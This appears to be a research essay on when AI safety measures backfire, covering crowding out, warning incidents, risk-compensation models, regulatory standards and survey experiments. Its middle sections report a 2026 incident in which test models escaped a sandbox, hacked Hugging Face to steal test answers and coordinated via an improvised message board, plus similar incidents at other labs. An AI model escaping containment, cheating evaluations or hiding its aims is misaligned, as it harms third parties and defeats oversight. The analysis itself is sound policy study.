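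The same reasoning applies to people. Someone who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's. That difference can still be large. For example, a person who worries about catastrophe may be less willing than the next candidate to hide a problem to improve a safety score.

This argument conflicts with the fixed-budget example about what happens to savings. If a charity developed a version of A that didn't slow development, a developer with a fixed budget would have the full 10% left for B and would remove 8 points of risk. A company that spends on safety only while doing so is profitable would keep the savings, unless B was also profitable. Outside help is worth much more in the first case, so a funder should find out what sets the company's budget before paying for work that the company wants.

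Safety research has been moving into the companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so they are more likely to eventually do any given project themselves. They clearly pay for some safety work without outside help. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its use of AI agents had outgrown its defences. A donor's offer to pay for that work would probably have added little.

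But an outside project fully replaces a company's work only if the company would have done the same work at the same time. If the company would have taken six months longer, the outside project adds six months of protection. Companies also have little reason to fund some work, such as research into how to verify a treaty limiting AI training, or alignment methods that would be useful only for much more capable systems. Outsiders who fund this work replace very little of what companies would have done themselves.

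### Preventing the incident that would have raised the budget

Safety work that prevents visible failures may also weaken support for further safety work. A warning incident alarms companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. That effort prevents further incidents, so the alarm fades and the effort falls again. This cycle pushes safety effort towards whatever level seems adequate for the dangers people can see. The actual danger may be far greater, since an AI that conceals its aims causes no visible incidents.

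If this is right, preventing an incident achieves less than it appears to, because the incident would have prompted others to do similar work. Preventing it might even do harm. Once AI systems are able to take over, a serious failure could itself be a takeover, so useful warnings have to come earlier. Someone who believes that only a treaty can prevent catastrophe might therefore want today's models to fail in public. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that developers should keep some methods of monitoring and restricting AI in reserve until they guess that the systems are almost dangerous enough to take over.

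In the earlier case, the weak measure removes 1 point of risk, the strong one removes 10 including that point, and the strong one has a 20% chance of adoption once the weak one is in place. Suppose a warning incident has a 50% chance of happening without the weak measure and no chance with it. By the crowding-out equation, the weak measure then does net harm only if an incident would raise the strong measure's chance of adoption by more than 16 percentage points, since half of 16 is the break-even drop of 8. If an incident would raise that chance by 5 percentage points, the weak measure still lowers expected risk by 0.55 points.

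That calculation leaves out the damage the incident does. An incident bad enough to change policy might kill people, and whoever held back the safeguard would share the blame. Researchers can sometimes get similar evidence without harming anyone. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the original model nor the public models that Anthropic tested went as far. An experiment like this will probably alarm fewer people than a real attack.

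People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident, or several incompatible ones. After Hugging Face was breached, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the breach proved that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. OpenAI concluded that safeguards needed to be stronger, but also that security teams needed to use more advanced models. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's apology also advertised how capable its models were, and that neither company had called for regulation. Even if legislators respond, they may pass cybersecurity rules that do little about an AI with harmful goals.

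Alarm may not slow a race either. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster costs a developer the same whether it leads or follows, so a greater fear of disaster doesn't make leading less attractive. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer 100 and has a 10% chance of happening whichever one leads. Each expects to lose 10 either way. If an incident convinces them that the cost would be 300, each expects to lose 30 either way. But if each thinks the chance is only 5% when it leads, the incident raises the expected loss it avoids by leading from 5 to 15, which makes the race worse. In this model, an incident slows the race only if it changes the developers' incentives, for instance by prompting governments to make them liable for damage.

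A warning can also come too late to act on, or not at all. Anyone who relies on one is betting that AI systems will fail visibly while people can still stop them.

The argument that safety work prevents warnings applies mainly to work that makes current models behave better or contains them when they don't. Research on treaty verification and on alignment methods for much more capable systems has little effect on how often today's models fail. Rules that make companies disclose incidents should make warnings more visible.

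Safety work could reduce concern even if it prevented no incidents. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes misleading or insufficiently useful work that gives people a false sense of security. Schmied also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, as expecting policy to depend partly on how tractable alignment research makes the problem look. Schmied gives about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but holds that estimate loosely.

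### What the Hugging Face breach was

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities, and it ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages, used it to get online, and then broken into Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. Hugging Face said the models had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets it hosts.

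According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were getting online without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed. So a warning can fail to raise a company's safety budget, even when its own staff notice it, if it doesn't reach the people who set that budget.

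OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A fairly ordinary measure could have prevented the incident. Whether preventing it would have been a loss depends on what the incident caused.

### What followed, and what the breach caused

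OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the breach alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

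Besides the breach, OpenAI had another reason. It had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the breach, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. Its own policy committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but elsewhere described the training pause as a commitment it had put into action after the breach.

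The dates help a little in working out what caused the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. OpenAI formally decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the critical level, so some of the slowdown came before that decision, though perhaps not before the first evidence about Astra. The immediate stop was clearly a response to the breach, and the extra monitoring was a response to Astra. The two-week pause probably had both causes.

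OpenAI's disclosure had its clearest effect at Anthropic, which searched its records in response and, on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly allowed the models online. Anthropic says that in August it identified transcripts the first search had missed, found a fourth incident dating from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on the website of Ted Lieu's office, reports Meta's disclosure that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system.

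The thermostat argument doesn't account for this kind of effect. One incident led a competitor to look for others, and it found one that had gone unnoticed for months. So more safety effort can, for a time, uncover more warnings.

Anthropic said its own incidents led it to pause outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly pause its internal tests, and stop using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also mentioned the 150 reassigned engineers, but that move had begun in April. Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them. No public incident forced the freeze, which suggests that a company with good internal monitoring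 can raise its safety budget without one.

Commercial motives may have played a part too. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations when they announced the pauses. Both also backed a coordinated industry-wide slowdown, but Anthropic had already called for a global pause in June, so the incidents can't explain all of that support. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work by early September.

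The breach had less effect on legislation than the timing of Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill suggests. The sponsors can't have written the posted draft in response to OpenAI's disclosure, because it is dated 13 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. The Next Web nevertheless wrote that it was no coincidence that the bill came so soon after OpenAI's disclosure.

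The incidents did give them a stronger argument. On 6 August, Lieu said the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Six House members had also proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to an article posted by Lieu's office, though they too may have started earlier. Alabama opened an investigation into the incidents, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). That response is easier to attribute to the incidents, but an investigation imposes no new safety measure.

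How much an incident alarms people also depends on what they learn about it and when. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and that the better question is why this one had such an effect. Disclosure may be part of the answer. OpenAI gave three outside researchers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to information about the hack. Their 91-page report in late August set off new concern, according to Platformer, which pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to reveal so much. A law requiring such disclosure would be a weak measure that produced warnings.

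Suppose OpenAI had monitored its tests and stopped the agents a day before they reached Hugging Face. It would already have had one of the main safeguards it adopted after the breach, and the evidence about Astra would still have been a reason to slow down. Anthropic might have searched its records later or not at all, and Lieu would have had a weaker case for urgency. These are real losses, but the monitoring would have done net harm only if they outweighed both the damage it prevented and its protection against worse incidents. To conclude that they did, one would probably also need evidence that the breach had made a strong law much more likely, and so far there is little.

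The events of 2026 support half of the thermostat argument, since a visible failure made companies spend more on safety. They don't yet show whether that spending falls when the incidents stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted its large paused training run on 28 August. The run resumed under stricter requirements, so the restart alone isn't a sign of fading concern. A better test would be whether OpenAI still pays for the extra monitoring after a long quiet period. A separate problem is that the new safeguards helped OpenAI go ahead with training a more powerful model.

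## When developers answer added safety by taking more risk

OpenAI resumed training a more powerful model once better monitoring was in place, so it may have been taking more risk because its systems had become safer. Such risk compensation changes w, the weak measure's direct effect in the crowding-out equation. An engineer who tests a safeguard on today's model will overestimate w if the developer responds to the safeguard by releasing a stronger model, or by releasing it sooner. If the response is large enough, w is negative, and the weak measure does harm even if it doesn't change the chance that a strong one is adopted.

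### Seat belts, racing cars and face masks

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in cars, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that these rules had not reduced deaths, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. The features saved some occupants, but drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Peltzman argued that seat belts encourage reckless driving by making a crash less harmful to the driver, an explanation repeated in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

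Later studies of ordinary drivers mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices protected people far more than the riskier driving endangered them. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of the effect. Racing drivers seem to respond more. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average.

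The size of the effect is still in dispute because it is hard to measure. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares several kinds of study. In crash tests and accident data, seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%. In statewide data, which include the many drivers who never crash, the figure is about 10%. Riskier driving may explain part of this gap. But careful drivers, who crash less often, are also more likely to wear belts, so the gap doesn't measure risk compensation alone.

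The same behaviour appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) found from phone location data that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. The researchers could not tell whether this cancelled the benefit of the masks.

### A model with one developer

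Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works out how far a single developer would go. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. (Here S stands for safety work, not for the strong measure.) The developer does none, so it can't respond by cutting its own. It sees S and then chooses C, which covers both how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe at once or proves safe. The developer maximises

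expected value = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The term e^(−C/S) is the probability of survival. It equals 1 when C is zero, falls as C rises, and rises with S. If everyone survives, the developer gets C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI and catastrophe counts as zero. Capability, C, is measured by its value to the developer.

Adding a little capability raises the value of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving at a rate of 1/S. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, which is at C = S − k. If S is less than k, it builds nothing. Putting C = S − k into the survival term gives

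probability of survival = e^(−1 + k/S)

If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does, because doubling S makes the developer double C. If k is 1, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. At S = 2 the developer chooses C = 1 and the chance is 61%, but at S = 4 it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. More safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

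This happens because safety work lets developers reach more capability at the same level of risk. With a 61% chance of survival, a developer can have one unit of capability at S = 2 and two units at S = 4. Trammell compares this to a government paying for better carrot farming. Shoppers will probably buy more carrots (capability), but they may not buy more potatoes (survival).

The developer in the example goes beyond two units of capability because S doubles while k stays the same. At C = 2 and k = 1, a little more capability raises the value of surviving at a rate of one-third but lowers the chance of surviving at a rate of only one-quarter. The two rates become equal at C = 3.

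Although survival becomes less likely, the developer is better off by its own values. Its expected value rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 1.89 at S = 4, and anyone who weighed the stakes the same way would welcome the change. But if the public values capability as much as the developer does and sets the value of life without AI at 10 rather than 1, the public's expected value falls from 6.67 to 6.14. The model therefore gives reason for concern mainly if developers have less to lose than everyone else or misjudge the danger.

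Misjudgement can do more damage than any difference in values. Suppose S is 2, but an impressive new safeguard that doesn't work convinces the developer that S is 4. The developer then chooses C = 3, and survival drops from 61% to 22%. If safety work instead raises S to 4 without the developer noticing, the developer stays at C = 1 and survival rises to 78%. *When is AI safety research harmful?* raises a similar worry that safety research makes deployment more likely, because it makes AI do more of what people want. If safety is very hard, an AI that seems safe at deployment is probably not. Evaluators should therefore be most suspicious of weak measures that reassure developers more than they improve safety.

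Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reach a bleaker conclusion from different assumptions. They argue that safety work does harm on average if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and safety measures let systems grow more powerful before failing. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that failure is inevitable. If a measure has a fair chance of preventing failure altogether, that benefit may outweigh the added harm of a worse failure later.

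### When the gains from capability run out

In Trammell's basic model, the developer can always gain more by adding capability. Suppose instead that C can't exceed 3, because nothing the developer could build would be worth more. The table compares the two cases for k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
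| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the limit, safety work lowers survival until the developer reaches C = 3 and raises it after that. Air travel seems to have followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly, while later ones made each flight safer without prompting much extra risk-taking, since passengers gain little from a reckless pilot. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, which may be why safety features increase risk-taking more on the track than on ordinary roads.

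The strength of the effect therefore depends on how much a developer is holding back. A company that already builds and releases everything it can cannot respond to a new safeguard by taking more risk. In 2024 Trammell thought that safety concerns were hardly restraining AI developers, but expected this to change once AI offered much larger benefits and posed much larger dangers. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this change has begun. A developer with a powerful unreleased model can respond to a new safeguard by releasing the model.

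A law can also set the limit. If a regulator holds C at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 increases survival from 61% to 78%. Without the regulator, the same safety work reduces survival to 47%. The weaker measure, safety work, is therefore worth much more alongside the stronger one, the cap, than alone, whereas the crowding-out equation assumes it is worth no more. Under these conditions, funders of safety research have an extra reason to want a cap.

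### Minimum standards along the development chain

A developer can also respond to added safety by doing less safety work itself, as when a charity pays for work that the developer would have funded. A legal minimum can have the same effect if it applies to another firm. Laufer and colleagues show when this happens, using a game between a developer and the specialist that adapts its model.

The regulator first announces minimum standards for the model the developer hands over, the finished product, or both. The developer then decides how much safety and performance to build in. The specialist sees the result and either adds to it or walks away. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

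In one of the paper's cases, each unit of safety or performance in the finished product adds 1 to revenue, which the firms split equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds plus the square of the performance it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table shows how different minimums change the outcome.

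| Minimum standard for safety | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Product 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
| Developer's model 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| Developer's model 0.5 and product 1 | 1.0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A minimum of 0.4 for the product reduces safety, even though the product would have exceeded 0.4 without it. With the minimum in place, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, saving 0.0625 in costs and losing only 0.05 in revenue. Any product standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

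Raising the product standard to 0.7 makes the product safer than it would be without a rule, but the specialist pays for all of it and keeps almost no profit. If the standard is too high, the specialist gives up and there is no product. A standard for the developer's model can't backfire in this game. The specialist earns the same from each unit of safety it adds, however safe the model already is, so it still adds 0.25.

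With suitable standards for both the model and the product, safety doubles and both firms earn more. An informal promise would not achieve this, because once the developer had supplied its 0.5 units, the specialist could earn more by adding 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The developer would expect this and supply less from the start. The standards let each firm trust the other to keep its promise.

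Laufer and colleagues prove that some product standard will backfire whenever costs have this squared form and each firm would voluntarily put some effort into both safety and performance. In simulations, standards could still backfire when the firms bargained over their shares of the revenue. A standard backfires only if it is no higher than the level the product would have reached without it. So a rule that only requires current practice deserves more suspicion than a stricter one, at least if it covers only the last firm in the chain.

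In the game, the developer supplies some safety without a rule because customers pay for it. Customers may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer errors, but protection against a catastrophe mostly benefits people who aren't customers. If firms earned nothing from that protection and had no other reason to supply it, a weak standard would have no voluntary effort to displace. The backfiring result therefore applies better to rules about ordinary product safety than to rules about catastrophes.

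The game also leaves out the possibility that the specialist makes the product less safe. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that firms adapting a model can remove its safety features, or make it more capable at fairly low cost. A standard that covers only the original model is therefore less dependable than it looks in the table.

### Cautious companies and reckless ones

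When several developers compete, a safety measure can change which of them leads. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can put the most reckless company in the lead. "P(doom)" is a common shorthand for the probability of a catastrophe.

The argument starts from the premise that companies with more capable AI also improve it faster. Better models attract investment and help design their successors, so a small lead grows.

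It also assumes that caution slows a company down. Safety checks take computing power, and a failed check may force a company to trace the fault and retrain the model. A cautious company may also turn down profitable contracts. The post cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department and the government's decision to designate the company a supply chain risk. The author thinks this may be the weakest of the four premises.

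Another premise is that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe, because they release powerful models, and use them internally, with less evidence that the models are safe. The last premise is that, without a strong campaign for regulation, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards outside researchers recommend than reckless ones will.

Under these premises, each new safeguard slows only the companies that choose to use it, so reckless companies pull further ahead. With less safety research, cautious companies would still take their own precautions, but they would stay close enough that a lucky breakthrough could put them in the lead. With both research and regulation, every company would have to meet the new standards. The author therefore wants more money for lobbying and advocacy, preferably without cutting research.

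How much a cautious company can slow down without raising the overall risk depends on how dangerous each company is. Suppose only the leader's AI can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 10% if the cautious company leads and 30% if the reckless one does. If both are equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 20%. A new safeguard cuts the cautious company's risk from 10% to 6% but slows it down. The overall risk rises only if the cautious company's chance of leading falls from 50% to below about 42%.

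The author concedes that even the worst companies might adopt some safety research, and in this example a little adoption makes a big difference. If the reckless company uses enough of it to reduce its own risk from 30% to 28%, the cautious company's chance of leading can fall to about 36% before the safeguard does harm.

Caution may also burden companies less than the argument assumes, or even benefit them. Researchers could make safety checks cheaper. Customers might prefer a company that is less likely to leak their data, and investors might fear a public failure. A reckless company could suffer a failure so serious that it had to undo months of work. The author replies that investors show little interest in funding or demanding safety, that the failures customers worry about may have little to do with extinction, and that a dangerous AI might hide its aims until it was too late to start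 again.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Events in 2026 give the sceptics some support. Anthropic's dispute with the government did not deter investors, and more than one company paused after the Hugging Face breach. But this is not evidence about competitors who didn't pause, and monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's could matter in a race.

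The argument also treats companies as permanently cautious or reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that people are less consistent. They analysed 338 participants, who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

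Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that they also tended to choose it when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, a cautious one that falls behind may drop its safeguards. That would make it more likely to stay in the race, but the public would lose the protection that the research was supposed to provide.

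Unsafe choices were about as common with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%. This is some evidence against strong risk compensation, since players who weighed the danger closely should have taken more risks when it was lower. But the participants risked only their own setback in a short game, while a company's managers can study the danger for months. And the findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their planned comparisons found no effect.

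### What to look for in release decisions

To measure risk compensation, an evaluator needs to know what the developer would have released without the safeguard. Maheshri and Winston criticise car safety studies that rely on police reports, which leave out every trip that ended safely. A list of AI incidents has the same gap, and a list of released models omits those that developers delayed, restricted or cancelled. The evaluator needs a record of all these decisions, with the developer's estimate of each model's danger before and after the safeguards.

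A developer could produce some of the evidence before the safeguard exists by writing down which models it would release, to whom and when, if the safeguard passed its tests and if it failed them. The difference between the two plans would show what extra risk the developer intends to take in response to the safeguard. It would also help to know how much longer OpenAI would have paused its large training run without the extra monitoring.

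Plans can be wrong or self-serving, so the evaluator should also look at what developers do. Maheshri and Winston recommend studying safety features that reach otherwise identical cars at different times. If a developer added a safeguard to one AI product months before adding it to a similar product, the evaluator could make the same comparison, provided the developer hadn't started with the product it planned to expand.

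Suppose a safeguard cuts an AI agent's failure rate from 2 to 1 per million tasks, and use of the agent then grows from 100 million to 150 million tasks a month. Over the same period, use of a similar agent without the safeguard grows by 20%. Without the safeguard, the evaluator would therefore expect 120 million tasks and 240 failures a month. At that level of use, the safeguard should have prevented 120 failures. But 150 million tasks produce 150 failures, so the safeguard prevented only 90, and the extra use cancelled a quarter of its benefit.

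Running more tasks is only one way to take more risk. A developer might also give the agent access to more sensitive systems, let it work longer without human approval, or use it to build the next model before any public release. The developer may take months to respond to a new safeguard, so a study that ends too soon will make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Because catastrophes are too rare to count, the evaluator has to rely on smaller failures and on deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Both can miss the danger if the developer, now more confident, builds a model that fails in ways the old one could not.

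## Experiments on whether a weak measure reduces support for a strong one

Risk compensation reduces a weak measure's direct benefit. The measure can also do harm by making voters and officials less willing to support a stronger one. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe a small but growing line of research on whether companies' voluntary efforts change public support for regulation. Other researchers have tested whether weak government policies reduce support for strong ones. Most of these experiments concern the environment, and their results conflict.

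### A green default and a carbon tax

In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments that paired a strong climate policy, a carbon tax of $40 a ton, with a weak one, a green default. Under the default, electricity suppliers would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. This would cost people almost nothing, but it would leave most emissions untouched because household electricity accounts for only a small part of them.

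In the first experiment, 201 Americans read about both policies and then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% of them adopted the tax.

Everyone had read about the default, so the difference came from being able to choose it. Some people seem to prefer a tax to nothing, but prefer a default to a tax. That isn't irrational, but it means the default displaces the tax.

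Another possible explanation was that people dislike adopting two policies at once. To check, the researchers offered some participants an unrelated default policy, enrolling employees in a pension plan. The pension default left support for the carbon tax at 44%, while the green default cut it from 45% to 26%.

Later experiments varied the order of the questions. Support for the tax was 61% among participants who decided on it first and 43% among those who decided on the default first. The same pattern appeared in retirement policy, where the weak measure was a pension default and the strong one was a larger Social Security programme funded by higher contributions.

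The table gives the main comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the weak policy had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Support for the strong policy alone or first | Support with the weak policy available or first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
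| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| Repeat, with the tax's burdens spelled out | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| Burdens spelled out, next experiment | 45% | 26% | below 0.001 |
| Carbon tax with an unrelated pension default | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
| Carbon tax, order changed | 61% | 43% | below 0.001 |
| Social Security, order changed | 59% | 41% | below 0.001 |
| Carbon tax, policy-school alumni | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
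| Social Security, policy-school alumni | 64% | 54% | 0.068 |
| Carbon tax, last experiment | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

Support fell in all nine comparisons that did not involve the unrelated default, but four of the drops were not statistically significant. Those four drops were 8 to 10 percentage points, and the other five were 15 to 19. The overall effect was clear when the researchers combined the climate comparisons. Its size is less certain, because two nearly identical tests, both of which spelled out the burdens of the tax, produced drops of 8 and 19 points.

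The effect also appeared among people trained in public policy. The researchers emailed alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, and 641 completed the survey. More than half had held a job that influenced policy, and among those people, the weak measure significantly reduced support for the strong one in both fields. But only about one in seven of the alumni emailed finished the survey, and their decisions were also hypothetical.

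### Voluntary action by a whole industry

A weak measure can also come from companies that hope to avoid regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic containers for food and drink. They then described a voluntary step and asked again. In the plastics case, either all manufacturers or half of them would use at least 70% recycled plastic in their containers in the ambitious version, or at least 30% in the modest one.

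The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a US conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. The first survey of officials had 923 participants. The next table shows how far support for regulation fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant considered three issues in turn, and each range covers all three. A negative number means support rose.

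| Group | All companies, ambitious step | All companies, modest step | Half the companies, either step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20 to 21 | 13 to 16 | 1 to 3 |
| Petition signers | 17 to 19 | 10 to 13 | −1 to 1 |
| Officials | 11 to 12 | 7 to 10 | −1 to 2 |

In a second survey, of 608 officials, the researchers varied how many companies took part. Support for regulation fell by 1 to 4 points when 50% or 55% of companies joined, by 4 or 5 points at 75%, by 7 to 11 at 95%, and by 12 to 16 at 100%, so the last 5% of companies made a noticeable difference.

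In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all companies joined. The published version says the effect was strongest when all of them did. This more cautious wording fits the numbers better, partly because a pledge by half the industry looked worse to people who had just heard about a pledge by all of it. If we count only each person's first issue and first pledge, pledges by half the industry reduced support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters and by 3 or 4 among petition signers and officials.

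Voters also wanted less regulation after companies acted voluntarily, and they too cared how many companies joined. In two further experiments with about 2,000 people each, on banning an insecticide and banning the sale of bluefin tuna, voters did not distinguish between ambitious and modest voluntary steps.

Some loss of support is reasonable, because a ban on plastic containers would achieve less if every manufacturer already used more recycled plastic. But this can't explain why voters responded as strongly to a modest step as to an ambitious one.

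Malhotra (2019) described simulations in which supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases if companies did nothing. The share fell to 16% after a modest step by the whole industry and to 4% after an ambitious one. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would therefore get most of the political benefit from the modest step, if its competitors took it too. If the same is true of AI, a modest pledge by every leading developer would weaken support for a strict law more than an ambitious pledge by half of them would.

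The surveys provide little evidence about national legislators. Only 11% of the officials in the first survey and 6% in the second worked at the federal level, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

### A climate fund before a real referendum

Critics of sustainable investing have called it a "dangerous placebo" that lets people feel they have dealt with climate change. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues tested this idea on 2,051 people in May 2023, a few weeks before Switzerland voted on a law to make the country climate-neutral by 2050 (*Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, 2023).

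Each participant put 1,000 Swiss francs into one of two real investment funds. The researchers told a random group that one was a climate fund and described its climate performance. The other participants saw only ordinary financial information. In the informed group, 76% chose the climate fund, compared with 30% of the other participants.

Participants then read the arguments for and against the law and could donate up to 250 francs from their payout to either campaign. The researchers selected ten participants at random and carried out their choices with real money.

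People who were offered the climate fund gave slightly more to the campaign for the law than those who weren't, whereas they should have given less if the fund had been a placebo. The average donation, with gifts to the opposing campaign counted as negative, was 35.1 francs in the informed group and 31.2 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Slightly fewer people in the informed group gave to the law's opponents (9.4% against 11.9%), a difference that narrowly missed significance. Their voting intentions also leaned slightly more towards the law, but not significantly. There was no sign of crowding out among people in the political centre, whose votes could have decided a close referendum.

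The team later repeated the experiment in the United Kingdom. The University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026) explains that the British version was linked to a climate campaign in parliament. The British results were similar, and with both countries combined, the effect on support was small and positive. The final paper, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues, 2026), says that the estimates reject crowding out and suggest modest crowding in.

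The larger sample makes this result more than a failure to find an effect. The stakes were still low, because with ten winners among 2,051 people, a participant who pledged 100 francs could expect to lose only about half a franc. But participants' answers were a fair guide to real behaviour, since about 66% said they intended to vote for the law and 59% of voters approved it in June.

Other researchers have also found crowding in. In *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people a financial stake in fossil-fuel or renewable energy companies and found that this increased support for action against climate change. The researchers had expected the stake to make people learn more about the subject.

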